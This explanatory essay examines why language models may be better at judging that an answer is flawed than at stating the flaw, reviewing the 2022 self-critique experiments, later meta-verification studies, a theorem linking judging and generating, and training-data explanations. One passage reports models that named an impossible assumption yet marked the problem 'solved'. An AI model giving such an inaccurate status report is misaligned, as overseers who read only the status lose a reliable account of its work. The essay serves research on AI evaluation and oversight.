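# Why recognising a flaw may be easier for language models than stating it

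## What does it mean for a model to recognise a flaw it does not state?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can check answers as well as write them. Developers use them to mark proofs, review computer code and rate other models' replies. A model can check an answer by giving a yes or no on whether it is flawed, or by describing the flaw. A model may be fairly good at telling good answers from bad ones but still, when asked what is wrong with a bad one, describe a flaw that isn't there. People who rely on the check then have a warning they cannot confirm. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, measured the difference between the two abilities in 2022, and there are now several competing explanations for it.

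Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, use a short story to introduce the tasks that their models learned. The story's narrator describes a quiet king who gives no orders and does every job himself, and at the end thanks him as "Minecraft Steve", a character in the video game Minecraft. An answer meant to summarise the setting places the story in a medieval kingdom and calls the king good and active, but never mentions the game.

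A *flaw* is a respect in which an answer is wrong or falls short of its task, such as the missing video game. A *verdict* is a yes/no judgement, or a score, on whether the answer has any flaw. Here the right verdict is yes. A *critique* states a specific flaw in words, for instance that the summary should mention the video game. That critique is *valid* because the flaw is really there. If a model gave the same verdict but wrongly complained that the summary misrepresents the king's character, its verdict would still be right but its critique would not be valid.

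Saunders and colleagues mostly relied on paid labellers to decide whether a flaw was really there. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a critique is a claim plus a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test, and is valid only if a particular checker upholds it within a fixed budget. Validity in this sense depends partly on the checker, which matters a good deal for Saunders and colleagues' 2022 results.

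### How a model gives a verdict and how it writes a critique

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and converts these numbers into probabilities. To get a verdict, one asks whether the answer has a flaw and looks at what comes next. Saunders and colleagues did not wait for the model to write "Yes" or "No". They read off both probabilities and computed

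score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

The other tokens cancel out, so the score depends only on the difference between the two logits, called the logit margin. If the margin is *m*, the score is 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), so a margin of 0 gives 0.5 and a margin of 2 gives about 0.88.

To write a critique, the model picks a token, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities and repeats this until the comment is complete. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a later OpenAI paper, describes critics that take a question and an answer, quote parts of the answer and follow each quotation with a comment on what is wrong with it. The 2022 models wrote a single comment, and they had to find fault even with a perfect answer because the prompt always had the word "Yes" before the critique.

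Because of this, the 2022 models also learned to judge critiques, using another yes/no score, the helpfulness score, to estimate whether a critique was valid and useful. In one randomly chosen sample, the largest model gave a summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights a flaw score of 0.51. Eight attempts at a critique produced five different ones, all about the misspelling "principals". The three that supplied "principles" got helpfulness scores between 0.58 and 0.73, and labellers accepted them. The other two, which proposed adding an "l" or an "a", scored 0.13 and 0.15, and labellers rejected them. Here the helpfulness scores separated the correct critiques from the incorrect ones, though only on a point of spelling.

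### The 2022 experiment

OpenAI wanted critiques that would help people evaluate work too long or too hard to check unaided. Such critiques are less helpful if a model can detect problems that it does not report. Saunders and colleagues therefore trained one model to answer questions, judge answers, criticise them, judge critiques and revise answers, all by imitating human labellers. Because the same model did every task, a weak critique cannot be attributed to a separate, less informed critic.

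The main task was topic-based summarisation, which means summarising one aspect of a story or article. The researchers added four synthetic tasks where a program could establish the truth. They trained separate models for these tasks, using programs instead of labellers, and skipped the training on helpfulness.

A flaw score and a written critique are hard to compare directly, so the researchers used each to choose the better of two answers (best-of-N selection with N = 2). The model writes both answers to the same question. To test the verdict, the researchers keep the answer with the lower flaw score. To test the critique, the model criticises each answer once, a human or a program decides whether each critique is valid (and, for summaries, how severe the flaw is), and the researchers keep the answer judged less flawed. They then compare the quality of the answers that each method kept.

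The *verdict-critique gap* is how much better the verdicts are than the critiques at picking the better of two answers to the same question. The 2022 paper calls it the CD gap, after "critique" and "discrimination". Unlike counting correct verdicts, this test gives a model no credit for noticing that a question is hard. The scale is narrow, though. If one compares the chosen answer with a random member of the same pair, a useless selector scores 50 per cent and a perfect one only 75, because half the time the chosen answer is compared with itself, which counts as half a win.

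The gap went in different directions on different tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | What a critique has to state | Verdict-critique gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Summarise one aspect of a passage | Any real shortcoming | Positive |
| 3-SAT | Set variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds | A clause that fails | Positive |
| Addition | Add two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
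| Alphabetising | Put a list of words in order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order | Negative |
| RACE | Answer multiple-choice questions about a passage | A question with a wrong answer, and the right option | Negative |

OpenAI's public summary, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), concluded that the company's models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate". This conclusion rests mainly on the summarisation task, where the gap between recognising and stating flaws was positive and showed no trend with model size. It does not apply to the addition task or the reading questions.

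Even for summaries, the human ratings that decided which answer was better were an imperfect standard. Labellers working alone found something to criticise in 54 per cent of the model's answers, while labellers who saw eight machine-written critiques found something in 78 per cent, so the raters had evidently missed many flaws. The verdict score was also trained on labellers' judgements, so it may have been good at predicting what labellers object to, which can differ from what is actually flawed.

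### Why the negative gaps are hard to read

A negative gap may not mean that a model can state more than it can recognise, because only the critique method had outside help. After the model wrote its two critiques, a human or a program discarded the false ones. The model could therefore get full credit for a true complaint even if it would itself have scored that complaint as doubtful.

Some arithmetic shows how large the effect can be. Take a pair of sums, one right and one wrong, and let *p* be the probability that the model's critique of the wrong sum correctly names a bad digit. Any complaint about the right sum is false, so the checking program rejects it. The selection then succeeds whenever the critique of the wrong sum hits, and half the time when it misses and a coin toss has to decide:

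p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2.

With *p* = 0.7, choosing by the critiques gives the right sum 85 per cent of the time. If the same model scores the right sum higher 80 per cent of the time, the gap is minus five points. But the model may have written an equally confident complaint about the right sum, and without the program nobody could have told which complaint to trust.

The reading questions fit this account. Critiques on RACE were close to perfect, and Saunders and colleagues remark that criticising was easy there compared with knowing when to criticise, which the checking program handled. They suspected that all three negative gaps would turn positive without the outside checker, but did not test this. They also noted that writing a critique may help a model to judge, as working through a problem in steps does, in which case some of the negative gap would be real.

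The same bias makes the positive result on 3-SAT more persuasive, since critiques did worse than verdicts there even with the advantage of a perfect checker. The result on summaries is less clear because human checkers can accept a plausible complaint about a good summary, which counts against the critique method.

For summaries, the researchers tried replacing the human check with the model's own helpfulness score, counting an answer as poor if its critique scored high. This did about as well as the version with a human, though the results were noisy, and generating eight critiques and keeping the best-scored one brought no clear gain. In the version with a human, people who saw eight critiques of each answer chose better than people who saw one preselected critique, but even they seemed to fall short of the model's direct verdict.

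The most informative of these variants used deliberately planted flaws, which were known without a labeller having to notice them. Labellers had written two answers to each question, an honest one and a misleading one with a serious flaw that would take a reader a long time to find. The largest model had to pick the honest answer. In one condition it used the direct flaw score. In the other it generated a number of critiques of each answer, kept the critique with the highest helpfulness score for each, and rejected the answer whose best critique scored higher. Generating more critiques led to better choices, but the improvement levelled off, and these choices were never as accurate as those based on the direct flaw score.

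That verdict-critique gap was measured on known flaws without an outside checker, and is probably the best evidence in the 2022 paper. However, the researchers warned that the helpfulness score might favour nit-picking over severe criticism. The Pompeo sample shows how this could happen, since a correct complaint about spelling scored 0.73. If answers are compared by this score, an honest answer with a spelling mistake could lose to a misleading one, even if the model had also written a valid critique of the misleading answer. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the model ranks its critiques rather than from what it can say.

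### A different gap: checking against producing

The verdict-critique gap differs from the *generation-verification gap*, which is the amount by which a model is better at checking answers than at producing them and does not involve critiques. Saunders and colleagues measured this second gap as well, by comparing answers chosen by verdict with answers chosen at random, and found it positive wherever the model could do the task to some degree. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) gives an example: models often write proofs containing wrong inferences that the same models reject when shown those inferences alone. A model that is better than another at producing answers can also be worse at checking them. In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.0 for writing undergraduate-level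 proofs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 54.0, but DeepSeek's model rejected 70.6 per cent of invalid proofs and Claude only 37.9 per cent. A model could be far better at checking than at producing and still explain every flaw it caught, in which case its generation-verification gap would be large and its verdict-critique gap zero.

### What researchers have measured since

The 2022 numbers are outdated because they came from GPT-3-style models that gave a verdict in one token, without reasoning first, and had learned to criticise only by imitation. Later work has mostly used a more direct method, known as *meta-verification*. Researchers take the cases where a model rightly objects to something and check whether the flaw it names is the real one.

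Kong and colleagues measured how often models reject invalid proofs for the right reasons, using 888 machine-written proofs that mathematicians had annotated error by error. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3 per cent of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1 per cent when its explanation and the location of the error also had to agree with the experts. The average drop across eleven models was 12.3 percentage points, or about a fifth of all correct rejections. This measure cannot show models doing better at critiques than at verdicts, because every rejection with the right reasons also counts as a correct verdict.

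A right verdict with a wrong reason does not prove that the model recognised anything either, because the model may simply object often. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, write that a judge which objects on the wrong grounds "has noticed that something is off without identifying the error", which will sometimes be true. In the proof data, GPT-5.5 rejected 21 per cent of the *valid* proofs and lost 18 points under the stricter count, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected under 4 per cent of them and lost only 3. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, found the same pattern in reviews of hardware code. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74 per cent of the buggy modules and correctly explained the bug in 41 per cent, but it also flagged 41 per cent of the correct modules, so frequent flagging alone could explain many of its correct "buggy" verdicts. Together, the twelve models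 that Mahmud tested named the real defect in 94 per cent of 1,309 such verdicts.

A model that only has to say which of two replies is better can be right half the time by guessing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports flawed critiques behind 26 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. It found hardly any correct answers with flawed reasoning in mathematical problem-solving, where a lucky answer is unlikely. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models for their reasons and counted how many of the human experts' reasons they gave. The best models recovered only about 40 per cent. On one pair of advertisements with a 100-character limit, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the reply that the expert preferred. o3 found that the other reply broke the limit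 and left out the product's name, while o3-mini praised emojis and clear labels. A low score does not always mean that the critique is false, since a model can name a real flaw that the expert left out.

A model can also state a flaw and still give a verdict that ignores it. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave models mechanics problems with one impossible value or assumption, so the flaw was in the question rather than in an answer. Thirteen models rejected such problems 279 times and named the planted flaw in 275 of those cases. Three recent models failed to reject a flawed problem 12 times. In 11 of these replies, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected version and still reported the original as "solved", so a program that read only the status would have missed the flaw.

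So the gap is large in some settings and almost absent in others, and any explanation has to account for both. The candidates are these:

- A verdict is a simpler output than a critique, because it needs one choice between two words where a critique needs a whole sequence of correct ones.
- Critiques are rare in the text from which models learn, so models get little practice at writing them.
- A model can judge an answer as a whole without localisation, that is, without finding the part that contains the flaw.
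- A judgement may rest on features that have no words, much as people tell cats from dogs at a glance and struggle to say why a given cat is not a dog.
- The knowledge may be present while the way of asking fails to bring it out, as with a small model that, as Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, report, answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions in a logic test although its logit margins largely separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones.

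## Is a verdict simply easier to produce than a critique?

If a verdict is simply the easier output, a verdict-critique gap is no more mysterious than a pupil doing better on true/false questions than on essays. The argument for this has three steps:

1. Someone who has a critique and knows that it is valid can also give the verdict, but someone who has only the verdict cannot work back to the critique.
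2. A verdict settles one yes/no question, while a critique picks out one flaw from many possible ones.
3. Every further choice that a critique requires is another chance to go wrong.

All three are partly true, but they give weaker support than one might expect to the claim that verdicts are easier to produce. Some of the experiments are evidence against it.

### From a critique to a verdict

If a model has found that a summary of the Minecraft story leaves out the game, it can answer "yes, flawed" without further work. That answer does not specify whether the flaw is a missing game, a wrong name or a spelling mistake. So a model that rejects every answer in which it has found a flaw will reject at least as many flawed answers as it can knowingly criticise.

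Even if a verdict is easier to produce than a critique, a model will not necessarily reject more flawed answers than it can critique. If it objected only when it had found a particular flaw, there would be no gap between recognising flaws and stating them. The argument also assumes that the model knows its critique is valid. The 2022 models often had no basis for knowing this, because their prompt made them find fault with every answer. Even a model that has found a real flaw may not act on it. Yang and Wang's models, for example, described an impossible assumption and then reported the problem as solved.

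A verdict can be harder to produce than a critique when the answer is good, because calling an answer good amounts to saying that no valid critique of it exists. For example, one failed clause proves that a proposed solution to a logical formula is wrong, but proving it right requires checking every clause. A critic who sees only flawed answers never has to establish that an answer has no flaws.

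Saunders and colleagues expected verdicts to be at least as good as critiques in general, but they describe a case where critiques could do better. Suppose a security vulnerability is common in code but nobody has discovered it. Labellers would mark code with this vulnerability as safe, and a model trained on their verdicts would make the same mistake. A model that had learned to predict which critiques people accept might still predict that people would confirm the vulnerability once someone pointed it out, and could then report it.

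### How much more a critique has to specify

The second step is easy to quantify in the 3-SAT task from 2022. Each clause in a 3-SAT formula joins three conditions with "or". In one example from the paper, the clause "not *g*, or *f*, or *a*" fails because the proposed solution makes *g* true and both *f* and *a* false.

A verdict on whether a formula is satisfied picks one of two possibilities, which is one bit of information. If the formula has 30 clauses and exactly one fails, pointing to that clause picks one of 30 possibilities, which is log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits.

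The 4.9 bits correspond to at most five yes-or-no verdicts. A model could find the failing clause by judging whether any of the first 15 clauses fails, then repeatedly halving the group that contains the failure. If each verdict is right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five are right only 77 per cent of the time. A model could therefore be 95 per cent accurate at verdicts and 77 per cent accurate at identifying the failing clause without any special difficulty in putting flaws into words.

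The calculation assumes that only one critique is valid. If *k* out of *n* possible critiques are valid, identifying one takes only log₂(*n*/*k*) bits. If variables are set to true or false at random, a clause fails one time in eight, because all three of its conditions have to fail. A formula with 30 clauses then has 3.75 failures on average, and pointing to one takes about three bits.

Summaries can be even easier to critique. In one of Saunders and colleagues' randomly chosen samples, the largest model wrote eight critiques of a summary about measures against the coronavirus, and labellers accepted six. At least three of those six made the same complaint, that the summary contained irrelevant material. Valid critiques of that summary were easy to produce, yet summarisation was one of the two tasks where verdicts did better than critiques. This may be partly because the summarisation test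 also counted how severe each flaw was, and fewer critiques name the worst flaw than name any flaw.

The bit count also puts the 2022 tasks in the wrong order. For the sum 505,579 + 900,050, the paper's example of a valid critique gives the position of a wrong digit and its correct value, 4. A seven-digit answer allows 7 × 9 = 63 critiques of this kind, or about 6 bits, which is more than for a 3-SAT formula with 30 clauses. If bits determined the gap, the gap would have been larger for addition than for 3-SAT, but it was negative for addition and positive for 3-SAT. The outside checker helped the critiques on both tasks, so it does not obviously explain the difference.

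The number of bits in an answer measures the size of the choice, not the work needed to make it. Models can easily copy a page of text, which takes thousands of bits. Whether a 3-SAT formula has a solution is a one-bit question, but no known method answers it quickly for every large formula.

### Does complexity theory explain the 3-SAT result?

Computer scientists have long studied problems whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find. In 3-SAT, a standard example, solving a formula may require a long search, while checking a proposed solution does not. Saunders and colleagues use this comparison to explain why a model might recognise errors that it could not avoid making, which supports a generation-verification gap.

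Checking a solution can be easier than finding one, but that does not explain the verdict-critique gap, because the critic already has the proposed solution. To judge a proposed solution to a satisfiability problem, a program checks whether each clause holds. The first clause that fails shows that the solution is flawed and also serves as the critique.

The 3-SAT gap must therefore come from how the models do the task rather than from the task itself. For example, a model might judge from many small signs that some clause fails without identifying which one.

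### Do errors multiply as a critique gets longer?

If a critique takes ten choices, and the model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time given that the earlier ones were right, the whole critique succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. With 99 per cent accuracy per choice, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) suggests that a similar effect makes facts harder for models to produce than to verify, because verification usually requires only "true" or "false", while an answer requires a sequence of tokens.

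A critique involves fewer choices than tokens, though. In the 2022 data, every 3-SAT critique opens with the same stock phrase, and once the model has chosen a clause, the rest is copying, so the clause is the only hard choice. Critiques in ordinary prose can also be worded in different ways, so an unexpected word is often harmless. A long critique that has to quote a line, name the rule it breaks and work out a counterexample comes closer to having ten separate chances to go wrong.

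A verdict can also be long, since current models often write pages of reasoning before they answer yes or no. This extra length can make the verdict more accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked in ten trials how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly found one. Although more steps mean more chances for error, breaking a hard step into easy ones can make each step accurate enough to lower the overall risk.

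Research on feedback for mathematical and scientific problems also suggests that length is not the main obstacle. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gave a model a correct reference solution alongside the flawed one, which improved its feedback, and then trained the same model to match that feedback without the reference. Because the reference makes it easier to work out what is wrong but does not shorten the critique, the improvement suggests that the model's difficulty was mostly in identifying the flaw rather than in writing the critique.

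### A theorem about judging and generating

Kalai and colleagues also proved a mathematical version of the claim that producing a valid output is harder than judging whether an output is valid. They start with a set of plausible responses, some valid and some erroneous. The model's *error rate* is the probability that it produces an erroneous response.

They then turn the same model into a judge. With *E* erroneous responses in the set, the judge accepts a response if the model would produce it with a probability above 1/*E*, and rejects it otherwise. To test the judge, one gives it valid responses half the time, drawn from the training distribution, and erroneous responses the other half, drawn evenly. The *misjudgement rate* is the share that it gets wrong. With *V* valid responses in the set, the theorem is

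error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − *V*/*E* − *δ*.

The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted responses and their share of the training data. Kalai and colleagues show that *δ* should be small after ordinary pretraining (the first stage, when a model learns to predict text), because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

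The bound follows from counting the judge's two kinds of mistake:

- Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a fraction *f* of the erroneous responses. That is *f* × *E* responses, each with a probability above 1/*E*, so the model produces one of them with probability at least *f*.
- Suppose the judge wrongly rejects a fraction *g* of the valid test responses. A calibrated model then puts a total probability of about *g* on everything that the judge rejects. The valid responses can account for at most *V*/*E* of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/*E*. The remainder falls on erroneous responses.

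Adding the two gives an error rate of at least *f* + *g* − *V*/*E*, minus the allowance for miscalibration. Half the test items are valid and half are erroneous, so *f* + *g* is twice the misjudgement rate, which explains the factor of two.

For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so *V*/*E* is about half a percentage point. If a calibrated model misjudges 20 per cent of the test items, it will give a wrong date at least 39 per cent of the time. The factor of two mostly corrects for a difference in chance error rates, since a judge that tosses a coin is wrong half the time, while a model that generates at random can be wrong nearly every time. It does not mean that generating is twice as hard as judging.

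One can apply the theorem to critiques by treating the question and the flawed answer as the prompt and the possible critiques as the responses. A calibrated model that often fails to tell valid critiques from invalid ones will then often write invalid ones. The bound gets weaker as more critiques become valid. With 30 clauses and one failure, *V*/*E* is 1/29, or about 3 per cent. With five failures it is 5/25, or 20 per cent, and once half of the possible critiques are valid it reaches 1 and the bound says essentially nothing. (Over many prompts, Kalai and colleagues take the largest *V* and the smallest *E*, so one badly flawed answer is enough to weaken the bound for all of them.)

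A more basic problem with using the theorem to explain the verdict-critique gap is that it relates writing critiques to judging *critiques*, which is what the helpfulness score does in the 2022 experiment, while the gap concerns judging *answers*. A model could be nearly perfect at telling flawed answers from good ones and still be poor at telling which complaints about them are true, without contradicting the theorem.

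It also applies mainly to models that have had only pretraining. Later training can disturb calibration, as Kalai and colleagues illustrate with GPT-4, and a model can avoid errors altogether by saying "I don't know", which the 2022 critics could not do.

### Facts that a model can recognise but not recall

Direct evidence that models learn to check before they learn to produce comes from Davidson and colleagues. They separate three kinds of generation-verification gap, which researchers often discuss as if they were one:

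- A *factual* gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it, as when someone can pick a name from a list but could not have come up with it.
- A *computational* gap arises where a solution takes more work to find than to check, as with 3-SAT.
- An *aesthetic* gap arises where one can recognise quality without being able to produce it, or in some cases to explain it.

Davidson and colleagues studied factual gaps because they can control which facts a model has seen. They used 150 invented facts, each stated in ten differently worded training sentences. One such fact was that "Hoibalbali" cures a disease named "Blue Striped Axzazari". They trained eight models on the sentences, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. At every pass through the data, they asked each model to name the cure, confirm the right cure and reject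 a wrong one. None of these questions appeared in training.

All eight models learned to verify the invented facts before they could produce them. At some points in training, verification was well above chance while production was close to zero. The gap usually closed with more training, although it persisted in the smaller Phi-4 model. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the invented ones collapsed. Verification declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point, especially in the larger models.

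The results fall into three regimes. With too little exposure to a fact, a model can neither verify nor produce it. With somewhat more, it can verify the fact but not produce it, and with enough it can do both. Davidson and colleagues found the same sequence in commercial models when they asked about events from 2002 to 2024. They asked about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which many sources report; NBA basketball scores, which fewer sources report; and winning lottery numbers, which get little lasting coverage. Older and less-reported events tended to fall into the first two regimes, and the lottery numbers never fully reached the third.

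For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct score 50 per cent of the time. It accepted 80 per cent of correct scores and rejected 88 per cent of false ones. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, the model will accept the correct score and reject the false one 70 per cent of the time (0.80 × 0.88), assuming its two judgements are independent. It will do the reverse 2.4 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases it will accept both or neither.

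The two tasks here differ in more than output length. Davidson and colleagues told the models to reason before answering, so even a verdict involved more than one token. The verification question also contains the name or score, so the model only has to recognise it.

A critic does not get this help, because a flawed answer contains the wrong fact and not the right one. GPT 5.4 can reject a false basketball score without knowing the true one. For facts like this, there may be no gap between verdict and critique if "that score is wrong" counts as a critique, but the gap could be large if the critique must also give the correct score.

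This does not carry over to every kind of flaw. In the addition task, critiques also had to supply the correct value, yet they did better than verdicts. That is because a model can recalculate a digit from the two numbers in front of it, which it cannot do for a basketball score it has forgotten.

In another of Davidson and colleagues' experiments, models were worse at verifying answers than at producing them. After the models had learned a fact, the researchers trained them on a version with a different answer. The models switched to producing the new answer, but when asked to verify, they accepted both the new one and the old one. Commercial models showed a milder form of this with the weekly Billboard Hot 100 music chart. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than to reject another random song from the top ten.

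All of these are single facts that need no chain of reasoning, and the invented ones appeared in short, clean sentences after pretraining. The results are good evidence about factual errors, but limited evidence about a mistaken step in a proof.

### Tests where checking was no easier than producing

Other researchers have looked for a general advantage of checking answers over producing them and have not found one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested 14 models on mathematics, trivia, truthful question answering and following instructions. Each model wrote several answers to a question, then saw them all and gave the number of the one it judged best. The researchers compared the chosen answers with answers picked at random from the same sets.

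Choosing gave a statistically significant improvement in only two of the experiments, both on trivia. LLaMA-2 70B went from 53.2 to 56.4 per cent correct, and GPT-3.5-turbo from 67.1 to 69.2. The smallest LLaMA-2 model did far worse when it chose, falling from 37.1 to 20.2 per cent. Giving a group of LLaMA-2 models more examples or asking them to explain their choices made little difference.

This casts some doubt on the idea that short outputs are easy. The model only had to name one of a few numbers, while producing an answer could mean solving a word problem in several steps. But to choose well, the model still has to work out which answer is right.

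However, the test left little room for an advantage to appear. Jiang and colleagues sampled high-probability answers from the model, so the candidates must often have been all right or all wrong, in which case the model's choice made no difference. GPT-4-turbo scored 93.6 per cent on the mathematics problems and could gain at most about six points. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest did improve slightly on nearly every task. Saunders and colleagues trained their models specifically to give verdicts and did find an advantage over random choice.

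How easy it is to choose also depends on how wrong the other answers are. When Jiang and colleagues replaced incorrect trivia answers with correct answers to unrelated questions, models were much better at choosing an answer than at producing one. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, found a more extreme effect with news summaries. GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the alternatives were off topic, but only 19 per cent of the time when they were subtly wrong. Human accuracy was roughly the same in both cases.

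West and colleagues conclude that models acquire the ability to generate more readily than the ability to understand. They compared models with people, and on 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did better than humans at writing answers and worse than humans at selecting them. This doesn't rule out a generation-verification gap, because a model could show this pattern and still be better at selecting answers than at writing them.

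*When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source* (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model without instruction training, was better at recognising valid reasoning than at producing it. The test used 51 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, none of which the model had solved in 1,024 attempts. The model met none of the pre-registered criteria for such an advantage, and the researchers cancelled a planned test of a larger model.

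They then claimed more broadly that models of up to 72 billion parameters show almost no such advantage, but the measurement behind this claim was faulty. The researchers had corrupted the reasoning in a solution and checked whether the model became less confident in the final answer. A reviewer noticed that the corrupted version still displayed that answer, so the model's confidence could stay the same even if it had detected the error.

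Four follow-up tests, including one that asked for an explicit yes or no, showed that the models did respond to the corrupted reasoning. Instruction training made the yes/no verdicts about five times better at separating sound from corrupted reasoning. The broader claim is therefore partly wrong, but the original result for the small model still holds.

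## Do models write poor critiques because they have read few?

Language models learn mostly from finished text. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that a writer who notices an error in an article deletes it, so the published page contains neither the error nor any remark about it. This suggests another explanation for the verdict-critique gap. Training text may contain few passages that pair a flawed text with an accurate statement of its flaw, in which case a model would get little practice at writing such statements.

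If models write poor critiques because they have read few, the gap between recognising a flaw and stating it results from what happens to be in the training text, and adding more critiques should shrink it. For this explanation to work, critiques must be not only rare but also rarer than whatever a model learns its verdicts from.

### Where a flaw and its description appear together

A critique is of little use as a training example if the model cannot see the text it criticises. Much published criticism fails this test:

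| Kind of text | Does the criticised text appear with it? | What the criticism usually contains |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Rarely: the review stands apart from the paper, which the authors may since have revised | Detailed reasons |
| Code review | Yes, where comments sit beside the changed lines; no, in a copy of the finished code | A reason, or only a fix |
| Marked homework | Yes, but most of it stays private | Marks, corrections, short comments |
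| Language-learning forums | Yes | A corrected sentence, often with no explanation |
| Arguments on social media | Often, as a quotation or an earlier post | A reason of uncertain quality |

Researchers who need flawed text paired with corrections often assemble the collection themselves. *The CoNLL-2013 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) describes a 2013 competition that used learners' essays in which annotators had marked each error's start, end, type and correction. One entry labels "past" as an article error and corrects it to "the past". The organisers note that a lack of such corpora had held the field back.

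*CSRP* (2026), a project on correcting Chinese text, further trained its model on a mix of 1.2 million correction samples and 4.7 million samples of general text. Many of the correction samples came from Lang-8, a website where native speakers correct learners' writing. The researchers evidently thought that general text alone would not teach the model enough about errors, but the mix they chose doesn't show how rare corrections are in ordinary web text.

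### What researchers have counted

No one seems to have published a count of critiques in general pretraining text. The nearest measurement comes from *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), which used a language model to search 200,000 randomly chosen documents from two collections of mathematical web text. The behaviours it looked for included verification (checking intermediate results) and backtracking (giving up an approach and possibly explaining why it fails). Both were infrequent, even though the collections were built for mathematical reasoning. The paper did not count critiques of other people's work.

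Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, counted words such as "wait", "but" and "hold on" in the examples that developers use for fine-tuning, the training that follows pretraining. The median example had none in five ordinary collections, compared with 30 and 170 in two large collections of worked reasoning written by models. The count is crude because "but" often has nothing to do with an error, and it covers only fine-tuning data.

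Even if critiques are a tiny share of pretraining text, there may be many of them. If one token in 100,000 belonged to a critique, a model trained on 4 trillion tokens would read 40 million tokens of critiques. Much smaller amounts of text can change a model's behaviour when they are concentrated in one stage of training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* describes a small Llama model that was trained on 8.3 million extra tokens of text rich in behaviours such as checking and backtracking, and then by trial and error on a number puzzle. It did about as well as a Qwen model that showed these behaviours from the start, while a Llama model trained on similar text without them improved little. However, the experiment measured how many puzzles the models solved, not how many valid critiques they wrote.

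There is also evidence that models learn from ordinary web text to point out errors. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from Essential AI, tested 40 snapshots of OLMo-2 models saved during pretraining. The researchers gave each snapshot a problem and a line of reasoning with a planted mistake, added "Wait," and let it continue. One snapshot, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 198 billion tokens, wrote, "Wait, we forgot the cow!" and answered 8.

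Snapshots trained with more computation acknowledged errors in words more often. The correlation with the logarithm of computation ranged from 0.49 on trivia to 0.85 on school mathematics. Snapshots also began to remark on their own mistakes before they could correct them. However, the program that counted these remarks checked whether the model acknowledged and addressed an error, a looser standard than naming the planted one. The researchers do not know which parts of the web text were responsible. Their results show that pretraining text contains enough critiques for models to learn something from them, but not whether models learn to write valid ones.

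### Verdicts are scarce too

The main objection to the hypothesis is that finished prose contains few explicit verdicts as well as few critiques. A writer who deletes an error leaves no record of having judged it wrong. Many of the verdicts that do survive come with a reason, so those passages are examples of critique too. Star ratings and ticks on homework add some verdicts without reasons, but they may not add enough to explain the gap between recognising flaws and stating them.

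One reply is that a model can judge a text without having read many verdicts, because it can use how improbable the text looks. Pretraining already teaches it to predict each token, and adding the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities gives a score for a whole text:

log P(text) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + …

If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is" and gives "Lyon" 0.001, the false sentence is 900 times less probable than the true one. This can happen even if the model has never read a remark that somebody got the capital of France wrong. But to write a critique such as "Lyon is the wrong city", the model has to learn when and how people write such sentences.

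If models recognise flawed text by its improbability, their verdicts could be good even when their critiques are poor. One weakness of this explanation is that correct text can also be improbable, for instance because it contains a rare name. Comparing two answers to the same question, as Saunders and colleagues did, only partly solves this problem.

The argument also works least well on a model's own mistakes. A model writes text to which it assigns a high probability, so most of its errors did not seem improbable when it wrote them. They may seem less probable given the rest of the answer, but a model that was confidently wrong about a capital city will probably still rate its answer as likely.

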